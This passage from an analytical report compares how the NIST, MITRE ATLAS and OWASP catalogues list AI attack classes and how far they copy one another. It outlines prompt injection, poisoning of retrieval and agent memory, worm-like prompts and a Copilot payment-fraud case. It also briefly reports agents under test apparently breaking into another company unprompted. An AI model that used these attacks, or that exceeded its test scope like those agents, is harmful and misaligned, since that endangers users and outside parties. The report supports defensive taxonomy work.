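|---|---|---|
| NIST, March 2025 | None | Covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks that AI systems start |
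| MITRE ATLAS, mid-2026 | Techniques for misusing agents and their tools | May describe single steps, but assumes an adversary behind them |
| OWASP LLM list, November 2024 | Excessive Agency | Covers damaging actions, but not coordination between agents |
| OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Rogue agents | Closest by name |
| Microsoft, November 2019 | Reward hacking | Fits the apparent motive, but not the break-in |
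| MIT, December 2025 | AI pursuing its own goals; multi-agent risks | Covers motive and coordination, in very broad terms |
| IBM, March 2025 | None | No entry for systems that act through tools |

ATLAS is the most debatable case. Its entry on hijacked agents covers an agent that carries out an outsider's commands, and no outsider was involved here. An analyst could treat OpenAI's agents as the adversary and describe the break-in step by step, though ATT&CK would probably be more helpful for this than ATLAS. Hugging Face might find that description useful, because a defender has to fix the same vulnerabilities whoever exploited them. But it would leave out what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents attacked a company that was not part of their test.

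Excessive Agency fits better because OWASP defined it broadly, but that breadth also makes the match less impressive. An entry that covers every damaging action by a model, for any reason, comes close to the catch-all that the coding rule excludes. It avoids exclusion because OWASP describes a mechanism on the developer's side, which is giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. The entry therefore fits better if OpenAI's agents had too many permissions than if they got round the limits on them.

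MIT's subdomains on conflicting goals and multi-agent risks together cover more of the behavior than any other catalogue's entries do. But a matching category is easy to find after the event. A team that had read both definitions in June would have learned that such behavior was possible in general, but probably not that agents in a test might organize an attack on another company.

The general failure was therefore described in print well before July 2026, but not in the two catalogues that cover only attacks. If NIST or MITRE adds an entry for agents that attack on their own initiative, the addition would count under the coding rule as an expansion with a change of scope, and probably also as an import. The listing date would show when the publisher decided to cover such failures.

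MITRE would also have trouble grading the new technique. "Demonstrated" seems too weak because the break-in happened to a real company, but "realized" requires a threat actor, and a group of agents being evaluated may not count as one.

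## How long catalogues take to list a failure, and how far they copy one another

Nobody can say yet how long NIST or MITRE will take to list agents that attack on their own initiative, if they ever do. Older failures give some idea. The listing delay is the time between the first public description of a failure class and the date on which a catalogue first published an entry for it:

listing delay = listing date − date of first public description

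The date on which a catalogue lists a failure shows only that its publisher had recognized the failure by then. Other specialists may have accepted it earlier or later.

Publication schedules make the date even less precise. Suppose a publisher's editors need L months to accept an attack, and editions come out every T months. The delay is then between L and L + T months, depending on when in the cycle somebody describes the attack. If descriptions arrive at a steady rate, the average is L + T/2. NIST's two final editions are more than 14 months apart, so the schedule adds more than seven months on average, however quickly the editors accept an attack. Monthly releases add about two weeks. A difference of a few months between two catalogues therefore doesn't show whose editors are more alert.

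### Six attacks and their dates

The table covers two attacks older than all the catalogues and four that researchers first described in 2022 or 2023. A blank cell means the publisher has no entry for the attack or that its first listing can't be dated.

| Attack | First public description | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Before October 2019 | October 2019 (draft) | October 2020 to June 2021 | July 2023 |
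| Membership inference | Before October 2019 | October 2019 (draft) | October 2020 to June 2021 | |
| Direct prompt injection | 2022 | March 2023 in a draft's glossary, January 2024 in its own section | October 2023 | Spring 2023 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | January 2024 | October 2023 | By October 2023 |
| Poisoning of a retrieval database | February to October 2023 | By March 2025, within indirect injection | March 2025 | October 2023 as an example, November 2024 in its own category |
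| Poisoning of an agent's memory | 2023 | | September 2025 | August 2026, within prompt injection |

NIST's October 2019 draft, which drew on earlier surveys, already listed model extraction and membership inference, so both attacks had been in print for some time. Because they are older than every catalogue, they can't show how long a catalogue takes to list a new failure.

The earliest paper on direct prompt injection is by Perez and Ribeiro, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) dates it to 2022. They wrote prompts that either hijacked GPT-3's task or made it reveal its developer's instructions. A blog post or social media message could well predate the paper, but searching for "prompt injection" is an unreliable way to find out because the name also covers a different kind of attack. The same survey includes "virtual" prompt injection,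 which happens during training and so is closer to data poisoning.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and called it a "completely uninvestigated attack vector". The paper also mentions a similar earlier exploit, in which a website adds a malicious prompt to text that a visitor copies and pastes into ChatGPT. This looks like direct injection because the user delivers the prompt, but an outsider wrote it. NIST's 2025 edition classes prompt injection as direct when the attacker is the system's main user and indirect when the attacker is a third party. By that definition the pasted text is closer to indirect injection, so February 2023 may be slightly too late as a starting date.

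The last two attacks in the table also appear in that paper. Greshake and colleagues note that an attacker could poison the documents a model retrieves. They also built a test application with a simple memory, in which an injection stored itself and took effect again when the model later read the memory. The version that covers these attacks also discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so its account of them may not date back to February. In October 2023, OWASP described the poisoning of documents that will become embeddings, so the first attack had been described by then at the latest. The second can be dated with reasonable certainty only to 2023.

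The ATLAS dates are also approximate. MITRE lists a technique for triggered prompt injections in its notes for September 2025, but its data file gives the technique a creation date of 4 November. That is more than a month too late as a listing date, while the creation date of the tactic "Command and Control" seems to be about six months too early. Errors of this size could change the length of a delay but would rarely change the order of the attacks.

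Using the date of the wrong version of OWASP's list would make OWASP look about half a year slower to list prompt injection than it was. The online reference page *prompt injection* dates OWASP's 2023 list to October, which is right for version 1.1, but the list had included prompt injection since the first draft that spring.

OWASP also defines prompt injection more broadly than NIST does. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers direct and indirect injection in a single entry and includes direct injections that a user causes by accident. NIST's taxonomy excludes accidents, so the two listing dates are for slightly different categories of failure.

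### The delays

The table below shows the delay, in calendar months, between the first description of each failure and its listing in a catalogue. It gives a range where either date is approximate.

| Attack | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | | At least 12 | At least 45 |
| Membership inference | | At least 12 | |
| Direct prompt injection | 3 to 14 for the glossary, 13 to 24 for the section | 10 to 21 | 3 to 16 |
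| Indirect prompt injection | 11 | 8 | At most 8 |
| Poisoning of a retrieval database | At most 25 | 17 to 25 | At most 8 as an example, 13 to 21 as a category |
| Poisoning of an agent's memory | More than 33 so far | 21 to 31 | 32 to 42 |

OWASP has the longest minimum delay in the table, 45 months for model extraction, almost entirely because its list started late. The list began in spring 2023, and OWASP added Model Theft that July. A new catalogue adds years of old attacks in its first few months, so the delays for those attacks mostly reflect how late the catalogue began.

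Only attacks that arose after a catalogue began can show how quickly it adds new ones. For NIST and ATLAS, those are the last four rows. For OWASP, only two rows qualify, because direct injection is older than the list, and indirect injection probably is too, by a month or more. OWASP may even have done well on injection because prompt injection was one of the main reasons anyone wanted a list of risks for language models.

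NIST's delays closely follow its publication schedule, and it listed both of the following attacks at the first realistic opportunity. Greshake and colleagues published their attack in February 2023, too late to reasonably expect it in the draft NIST released on 8 March. Vassilev and colleagues included it in the next version. For the energy-latency attack, MITRE's data file cites a paper, *Sponge Examples*, whose number dates it to June 2020. NIST listed that attack 33 months later, in March 2023, but had published no version of the taxonomy in between.

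Memory poisoning is different because NIST has had a chance to list it and has not. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues mention that agents may have memory and describe security research on agents as still in its early stages, but they have no entry for poisoning that memory. A security team that planned its tests only from NIST's index would not test for it. An average listing time that left out such cases would make NIST look faster than it is, because it would cover only the attacks NIST had listed.

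MITRE seems to have become slower to list failures, even though it was publishing ATLAS more often. It took 8 months to list indirect injection, at least 17 to list the poisoning of a retrieval database and at least 21 to list memory poisoning. MITRE was probably not waiting for stronger evidence, because it has listed membership inference since 2021 at the latest and still grades it only "feasible", while it grades indirect injection and both kinds of poisoning as "demonstrated".

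More likely, at least for memory poisoning, researchers demonstrated the attack before many products were vulnerable to it. Greshake and colleagues tested it on an application they had built, and few products had a memory to poison in 2023. They mentioned that ChatGPT's plugins could be extended to save conversations, whereas in 2025 MITRE described memory as a common feature of language models. Some of the delay was therefore the time memory took to spread, and editors could reasonably postpone listing an attack on a feature that few people used.

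MITRE also lists techniques in batches. At least thirteen techniques in the data file have the creation date 12 March 2025. They include the poisoning of retrieval databases and the use of prompts that make a model repeat them in its output, so that they spread to other models. Greshake and colleagues had described such prompts in 2023 as a kind of computer worm, which an email assistant could pass on to everyone it wrote to. Techniques entered on the same day get the same date whether they were first described two years or two months earlier, so the dates don't show which attack came first.

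### One paper behind several entries

Three of the six rows in the table and the self-spreading prompts go back to Greshake and colleagues. A chart of ATLAS's listing dates would show new attacks in October 2023, March 2025 and September 2025, but the same small group of researchers had written about all of them in 2023.

NIST's 2025 section on indirect injection is about four pages long and cites one work twelve times. That work is almost certainly Greshake and colleagues' paper, because the section's examples, such as blocking a chatbot's search function or sending an email that instructs the model to forward it, closely match the threats in the paper. This reliance is reasonable, since NIST set out to summarize the literature and the paper was the first systematic account of the attack. But NIST's entry adds little independent evidence that the attack exists, beyond the judgment of six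 informed people that the paper was right.

The evidence in ATLAS is more plausibly independent. MITRE based its 2023 additions on cases from that year, including the leak through a ChatGPT plugin and an attack on MathGPT, a service that used GPT-3 to answer mathematical questions. In the MathGPT case, prompt injection gave an attacker access to the server's settings and its GPT-3 API key, which could have been used to run up charges on the owner's account. Even if MITRE's staff first learned about prompt injection from the same papers as everyone else, the cases show that it worked on services open to the public.

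### Shared contributors

The publishers have overlapped from the beginning. MITRE employees wrote most of NIST's first draft in 2019. A year later, MITRE and Microsoft launched the matrix that became ATLAS, eleven months after Microsoft had published its own catalogue of AI failures. Microsoft also worked with MITRE on the 2023 additions, so the ATLAS entries for prompt injection partly record what Microsoft had recognized. MITRE says that well over 100 organizations collaborate on ATLAS, but how much this protects against any one company's view depends on how many of them write techniques rather than comment on drafts.

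For attacks on agents, the most important contributor is Zenity. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which the attacker got Copilot to give a user the wrong bank details while citing a reputable file. The user then sent the money to the attacker. Zenity and MITRE drew several techniques from this case. The two that Zenity Labs names first are both in the batch of 12 March 2025. Poisoning retrieval databases has the same date and fits the case well, so it probably came from there too.

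Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in the next round of its work with MITRE, while MITRE's notes for the September 2025 release list 15. The 14 include context poisoning, that release's best candidate for a new failure class. Zenity says the two organizations were adapting techniques from its own AI Agents Attack Matrix. Context poisoning was probably already in that matrix. If so, it counts as an import under the coding rule, and ATLAS was at best the second catalogue to list it.

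Zenity also contributed to the first ATLAS update of 2026, for which it describes five techniques and a case study, SesameOp. Zenity based the case study on published research, so the entry reached ATLAS from the original investigators through a company that sells security for agents. The case was real, but the ATLAS entry and a Zenity blog post about it do not independently confirm the investigators' report.

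One of the five techniques, "AI Agent Clickbait", shows why it matters who contributes. It covers web pages that lure an agent into clicking, downloading or running something, and Zenity presents it as a new class of attack. In its main example, an agent researching suppliers reads hidden instructions in a page's metadata and follows them. This is plainly indirect injection, and Greshake and colleagues had already found that instructions on a web page could control Bing's chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. A misleading button with no instructions in it might be something else, though such buttons have deceived people for decades. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial reason to present as new what a neutral editor might call a variant, and it also supports OWASP's list.

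OWASP and MITRE also cite each other. In 2026, according to Invicti, OWASP replaced the links in its separate entries with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks. Three of the nine are MITRE's, including ATLAS, three are OWASP's own, two are NIST's and one is the Cloud Security Alliance's. The two NIST documents are its framework for managing AI risk and a companion document, not its adversarial machine learning taxonomy, so the appendix is no evidence that OWASP borrowed from that taxonomy.

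A mapping is weak evidence of copying, because it records only that an editor thought two entries corresponded, and an editor would also match them if two teams had discovered the same attack separately. But mapping makes later borrowing more likely, because an editor who fills in the table will notice every risk that is missing from the other catalogue. The 2026 mappings refer to fixed versions of each framework, which will help anyone who later tries to work out which framework listed a risk first.

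The NIST, OWASP and MITRE entries on attacks that exhaust a system's resources probably all draw on one paper, *Sponge Examples*. NIST relied on a single paper for the energy-latency attack, and OWASP cited a paper on such attacks in its 2023 entry on denial of service. In March 2026 MITRE created a sub-technique called "Resource-Intensive Queries", and its data file cites *Sponge Examples* and the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10. The attack's presence in all three catalogues may well reflect one experiment from 2020 rather than three teams recognizing it separately.

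It is also uncertain whether MITRE or NIST listed the attack first. ATLAS has had a technique for denial of service since 2021, and its description now mentions inputs that need "heavy amounts of useless compute". The current data file keeps only the latest text, so it doesn't show whether the 2021 description mentioned them too. If it did, MITRE listed the attack two years before NIST, and the 2026 sub-technique is a refinement.

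### What agreement is worth

A simple calculation shows how much copying can matter. Suppose that a publisher wrongly treats a mere variant as a new class one time in five. If three publishers decide independently, all three will make the same mistake with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the second and third always copy the first, the probability is 20%. If they copy it half the time and otherwise decide for themselves, it is

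0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10%, thirteen times as high as with independent publishers. The figures are invented, but they show that even occasional copying removes most of the assurance that three matching entries seem to offer.

Copying also distorts the delays, because a publisher that takes its entries from a quicker one will have short delays without having noticed any failures itself. If OWASP took denial of service from NIST in 2023, for example, its delay reflects how often it was revising its list that year and is no evidence of how well it follows research.

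The poisoning of retrieval databases is the table's best example of independent agreement. MITRE created its entry for the technique on 12 March 2025, and eight days later NIST's review board approved the edition that covers the attack, so neither is likely to have copied the other. They also used different evidence. MITRE probably relied on the attack on Copilot, while Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST edition, cite two research projects, PoisonedRAG and Phantom. In Phantom, a single poisoned document gave an attacker several kinds of control over a model's answers.

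But NIST treats the attack as a technique of indirect injection, while MITRE lists it separately and says the planted document may contain either instructions or false information. MITRE has the better argument. A document that gives the wrong bank account number contains no instruction, and a model that repeats the number is doing what its developer asked, so this isn't prompt injection. The fact that both publishers list the attack is therefore good evidence that attackers can poison these databases, but much weaker evidence that the field had accepted a new class.

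Microsoft listed memory poisoning in April 2025, MITRE in September 2025 and OWASP in August 2026. The three publishers are connected. Microsoft helped to found MITRE's ATLAS, Zenity helped to write the ATLAS entry and supports OWASP's list, and OWASP maps its risks to ATLAS. None of these links proves copying, and the publishers classified the attack differently. Microsoft labelled it an existing failure, MITRE gave it a technique of its own and OWASP put it under prompt injection. Editors who were merely copying would probably have classified it the same way. For dating purposes, it is still safer to count the three entries as one recognition, made by April 2025 at the latest, and to treat the two later entries as a record of how the idea spread.

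## Whether the revisions yield a rate of discovery

Three matching entries across the catalogues may stem from a single discovery, so the total number of entries is not the number of discoveries. A more careful count might still show whether people are finding new kinds of AI failure faster than they used to.

### The case for a series

The records are public and dated, and publishers wrote most of them before the incidents that later tested them. OWASP described excessive agency in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so knowledge of the break-in can't have shaped the entry. Asking specialists today what they worried about in 2023 would be less reliable, because they know what happened next.

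Outsiders have also kept old copies, which makes it hard for a publisher to rewrite a taxonomy's history. A copy of MITRE's ATLAS data from 31 March 2022 has twelve tactics. It lacks the four whose later creation dates suggested that MITRE had dropped and restored them, so in this case a reconstruction from dates and totals was right.

A series could be useful even if most additions were not new failure classes. If only one addition in ten were a new class, and that share stayed the same every year, the totals would be ten times too high but would still rise faster when discovery sped up.

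The argument has five premises:

- Additions reflect new recognition, or at least a steady share of them does.
- Entries are comparable in size.
- The catalogue's scope and its editors' effort are stable.
- The dates are accurate.
- Few failures are missing.

### Testing the premises

Most additions do not reflect newly recognized risks. At most 17 of the 201 techniques that MITRE called new in ATT&CK's 2020 release reflected such risks, as did at most one of the six or more new names in OWASP's 2025 edition. The share that does might still be steady from release to release, and ATLAS has enough releases for a rough check, given below.

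Entries also differ greatly in how much they cover. MITRE's data from March 2022 has 63 techniques and sub-techniques, but they describe only about eight distinct ways for an AI system to fail: poisoned training data, backdoors, evasion, membership inference, reconstruction of training data, model extraction, overloading and floods of false alarms. Four are ways to craft a misleading input, and three are places to read about a company's research, such as "Technical Blogs". A single entry on OWASP's list covers all prompt injection.

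The premise about scope and effort is false for ATLAS. MITRE extended it to generative AI in 2023 and to agents in 2025. ATLAS grew from about 90 entries in November 2024 to about 170 in May 2026, and the sixteen-company project that Cunningham and Dotter describe may account for more than half of that growth. If the project's sponsors lost interest, ATLAS would probably grow more slowly even though attackers would be just as inventive.

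Some of the creation dates are wrong by months. The current data file for MITRE's list gives 12 March 2025 as the creation date of its entry on prompts that make a model repeat them in its output, but a copy of the list made no later than November 2024 already includes the technique.

Checking old copies of a taxonomy can also correct the date assigned to a risk. MITRE's March 2022 data includes a technique called "Cost Harvesting", which covers running up a victim's bills, including with sponge examples, inputs that make a model use as much energy as possible. MITRE therefore listed the energy-latency attack at least eleven months before NIST did, and the sub-technique it created for such queries in 2026 refined its coverage of a risk it had already listed.

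But copies have their own errors. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, keeps a version of ATLAS in its own format. One update removed the suffix "(ATLAS)" from at least ten names that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK. For example, "Valid Accounts (ATLAS)" became "Valid Accounts".

A program that matched names would report ten removals and ten additions, none of which MITRE had made. The same update did widen the "GPU Hardware" entry, which is now called "Hardware" and covers other kinds of chip. MISP's version also files "Malicious Package" under a technique for poisoning datasets, although its ID number places it under "User Execution".

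Omissions are common too, but critics can overstate them. Arpashree's *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* is a guide from Akto, a security vendor that sells testing for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. She points out that ATLAS has no technique named for MCP and calls this a real gap, but she also says that broader entries on agents' tools cover the risk and that ATLAS has had a case study of a compromised MCP server since January 2026. This looks more like a missing label than a missing failure class, because a new connection standard is not a new mechanism. NIST's taxonomy has no entry for memory poisoning or for failures without an attacker, and these omissions are more serious.

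### How fast ATLAS grew

By the count in MITRE (2021), ATLAS opened in June 2021 with 47 techniques and sub-techniques. By September 2025, MITRE counted 112, a net rise of 65 entries in 51 months:

65 / 51 × 12 ≈ 15 entries a year.

Few years were close to this average. The totals in MITRE's notes for October 2021 were the same as at launch, but by the end of the following March there were 16 more entries. The September 2025 release alone added 15 names, almost a quarter of the total increase.

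The rate also depends on the end date of the calculation. If the September release removed no entries, ATLAS had 97 the month before, which gives a rate of 12 a year. An end date of May 2026, when ATLAS had about 170 entries, gives 25 a year.

Even the net figure omits some changes. The November 2024 copy has at least 39 sub-techniques. Version 5.0.0 has 46, eight of them new, so at most 38 of the old ones remained. MITRE must have removed at least one or turned it into something else.

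MITRE's notes from 2021 give totals without names, so the first 16 additions can't be sorted from them. Sorting can start with the March 2022 data. The copy from November 2024 has at least 27 identifiers that were not in use in March 2022:

| What the entry covers | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Old material that MITRE moved | 2 | ML Intellectual Property Theft |
| Ordinary intrusion, with a counterpart in ATT&CK | 6 | Phishing, Unsecured Credentials |
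| The harm that an attack does | 5 | Financial Harm, Reputational Harm |
| A working model that criminals use to deceive people | 1 | Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM |
| A finer version of an attack on the 2022 list | 4 | Publish Poisoned Models |
| Prompt injection and its varieties | 5 | Direct, Indirect, LLM Jailbreak |
| Other attacks involving language models | 4 | LLM Plugin Compromise, Publish Hallucinated Entities |

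Only the last two rows could contain new failure classes. Prompt injection is clearly one, and "Publish Hallucinated Entities" is probably another. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it. Nothing on the 2022 list covers this. Plugin compromise, theft of the developer's instructions and leaks of sensitive data are more doubtful, because they overlap with prompt injection or with older entries on extracting information. Including those three, and counting direct and indirect injection separately, gives six new classes.

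The next table combines these results with the coding of the later releases. The "possible" classes exclude probable imports but include every doubtful case. The "probable" classes include those that coincided with a change of scope, even though the strict low count would exclude them.

| Period | Net rise in entries | Possible new classes | Probable new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to November 2024 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
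| December 2024 to August 2025 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| **Total** | **49** | **17** | **4 or 5** |
| **Rate per year** | **14** | **about 5** | **1.1 to 1.4** |

The figure of eight possible classes for the middle period is a placeholder, reached by counting the whole net rise as new. The one probable class is the poisoning of retrieval databases. Excluding refinements and imports therefore lowers the rate from 14 a year to between one and five, and the lower end seems more likely.

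Probable new classes make up roughly one in ten of the additions in each period in the table, which offers some support for a steady share. But if that share had held after September 2025, there should have been about six new classes among the next 58 entries, which MITRE added in only eight months. The sample of 2026 techniques coded earlier has perhaps none.

The numbers are also too small to show a trend. Even if the coding correctly identified five new classes in those three and a half years, and discoveries arrived independently at a constant average rate, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about one every two years to more than three a year. The rate could have doubled during the period without a clear change in the data.

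### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A rate of past discovery would matter less if researchers could directly estimate how many failure classes remain unseen. Statisticians have methods for a similar problem, estimating how many species live in a forest when a survey has found only some of them.

One is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If N is the number of recorded incidents and n₁ is the number of failure classes that occur exactly once among them, then

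chance that the next incident belongs to an unseen class ≈ n₁ / N.

We can see why by setting aside each recorded incident in turn and checking whether its class appears among the others. The class is missing only if it occurs once in the record, which is true of n₁ of the N incidents.

The other is the Chao1 estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao devised. If S is the number of classes seen so far and n₂ is the number seen exactly twice, then

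estimated total number of classes = S + n₁² / (2 × n₂).

If many classes have occurred once (n₁) and few have occurred twice (n₂), most classes must be rare, and others that are just as rare have probably not occurred yet. The estimated number of these unseen classes is best treated as a minimum, because a large number of extremely rare classes would hardly affect n₁ or n₂.

In an invented example, investigators sort 200 incidents into 20 failure classes, of which six occur once and three occur twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6 / 200, or 3%. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of classes is 20 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 26, so at least six are probably still unseen.

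Neither Good–Turing nor Chao1 works on a catalogue, because a catalogue lists each class once, however often it occurs. If we treat the 112 ATLAS entries of September 2025 as observations, the number of classes seen exactly once (n₁) and the total number of observations (N) are both 112. Good–Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next incident will belong to a new class, and Chao1 requires dividing by the number of classes seen exactly twice, which is zero.

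Counting catalogues instead, so that a class listed by two publishers counts as seen twice, is misleading because publishers copy from each other. Suppose the catalogues list 20 classes between them, eight of which appear in only one catalogue and four in exactly two. Chao's formula, without a correction for the small number of catalogues, gives an estimate of eight unseen classes. If a second publisher then copies three of the eight, five classes appear in only one catalogue and seven in exactly two. The estimate drops to about two, so the lists look almost complete even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

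The estimates therefore need counts of incidents, and the available counts have problems:

- OWASP's classifiers sorted thousands of records into categories that existed already. A program that has to choose from a fixed list can't find a class that is not on it, so the records it set aside are the ones to search for new classes.
- ATLAS case studies list the techniques involved, but contributors choose which cases to submit and may prefer unusual ones. That would make n₁ too high. Some are also experiments. In the first, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained their own detector of malicious traffic and then altered the traffic until it got through.
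- Vectra AI describes a scheme for sharing anonymized incident reports, labelled with ATLAS techniques. This could be a better source, but organizations decide what to share, so embarrassing failures may be missing.

Even with better records, both formulas would have a more basic problem. They assume a fixed set of classes that occur with fixed frequencies, but new technology changes the set. For example, no number of incidents with image classifiers could have shown how likely a language model was to obey a hidden instruction.

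In the invented example, suppose that a fifth of next year's incidents will involve a kind of product that didn't exist when investigators collected the 200 records. The 3% estimate applies only to the other four-fifths, which contribute 2.4 percentage points. The records contain no information about the new products, which could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall chance that an incident involves a new kind of failure is between 2.4% and 22.4%.

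Good–Turing and Chao1 might still help estimate how many failures people have overlooked in systems that have been in use for years, but they can't estimate how many the next technology will create. Most people who ask how many AI risks remain undiscovered probably have those future failures in mind.

### Designing a better series

A better series would use one fixed codebook for every edition of every catalogue. Researchers would write it before looking at the totals, so that they couldn't adjust the definitions to produce an interesting trend. The coding rule used here would at least need to add a code for entries that overlap with older ones and treat the first edition of a new catalogue as a baseline.

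Two people should code every change independently, without seeing the publisher's name or the date where possible. A coder who knows that a release was about agents may be more likely to see its changes as new. Published guides differ on where cases belong. Arpashree gives a tool that becomes malicious after people approve it as an example of "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", while MITRE has a separate technique for that pattern, "AI Supply Chain Rug Pull".

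The coders should also report more than how often they agree. Suppose each of them labels 20 of 100 additions as expansions, and they give the same label to 84. That sounds good, but coders who chose at random in the same proportions would agree on about 68 (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

In this example, at least one coder saw an expansion in 28 of the additions, but both coders did in only 12, and a graph of new classes could be based on either count.

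Each class should enter the series at the date of its first public description, with a range where the date is uncertain. This would remove most of the distortion from publication schedules, but the series would undercount recent failures, because catalogues can take two or three years to list a failure. A series compiled from them in October 2026 would be missing many of the failures that researchers had described since 2024, so discovery would seem to slow down just before the series ended. Compilers could use past delays to estimate how many failures are missing, as epidemiologists do with late reports of disease, or leave the latest years off the graph.

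Grades of evidence should also have dates, so that readers can plot failures that researchers had shown to be possible separately from failures that had hurt somebody.

Adjusting for effort is the hardest part. The simplest method is to divide the number of new classes by some measure of work, such as papers published or people contributing. This works only if twice as many researchers find twice as many failures, which seems unlikely, since the easiest ones are probably found first. Where good incident data exist, a better method is to draw the same number of incidents at random from each year and count the classes in each sample. A year with 5,000 reports would then not show more classes than a year with 500 just because it had more reports. Another method is to pay the same number of reviewers to search for the same number of hours every year. That would be expensive, but it would keep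 at least one kind of effort constant.

Publishers could make this work much easier. MITRE publishes a detailed list of changes for each new version of ATT&CK, in both human-readable and machine-readable formats. A similar file for every catalogue would save coders from reconstructing changes from old copies. The file would be even more useful if it gave a reason for each change, as MITRE did for ATT&CK in 2020.

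Of the works already described, the closest precedents each do only part of this. MITRE's 2020 list gives reasons for changes but no dates of discovery. Microsoft's labels separate novel failures from existing ones, but only in a single edition. Slattery and colleagues came nearest to a common codebook by applying one coding scheme to dozens of frameworks, but they counted statements about risk rather than newly recognized classes.

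### Uses that don't need a rate

The revision records are already useful for questions about a single failure. If a programmer installed a malicious package in December 2024 because a chatbot had invented its name, an investigator or insurer could check the November 2024 copy of ATLAS, a public catalogue, and find the attack already listed. That could help them decide whether the company should have tested for it.

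The records can also show which of two entries was listed first if the gap between them is much larger than the likely errors in their dates. MITRE had listed sponge examples by March 2022 and listed indirect prompt injection in October 2023. Those dates are 19 months apart, so an error of six months in either would not reverse their order.

Security teams can apply the distinction between expansion and refinement even to a single new release of a taxonomy. They can match each addition to the tests they already run and see which additions those tests don't cover.

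The raw totals are the right numbers for measuring review workload. A team that reviews every ATLAS entry had about 58 more entries to read in May 2026 than in September 2025, whether or not any of them described a new kind of failure.
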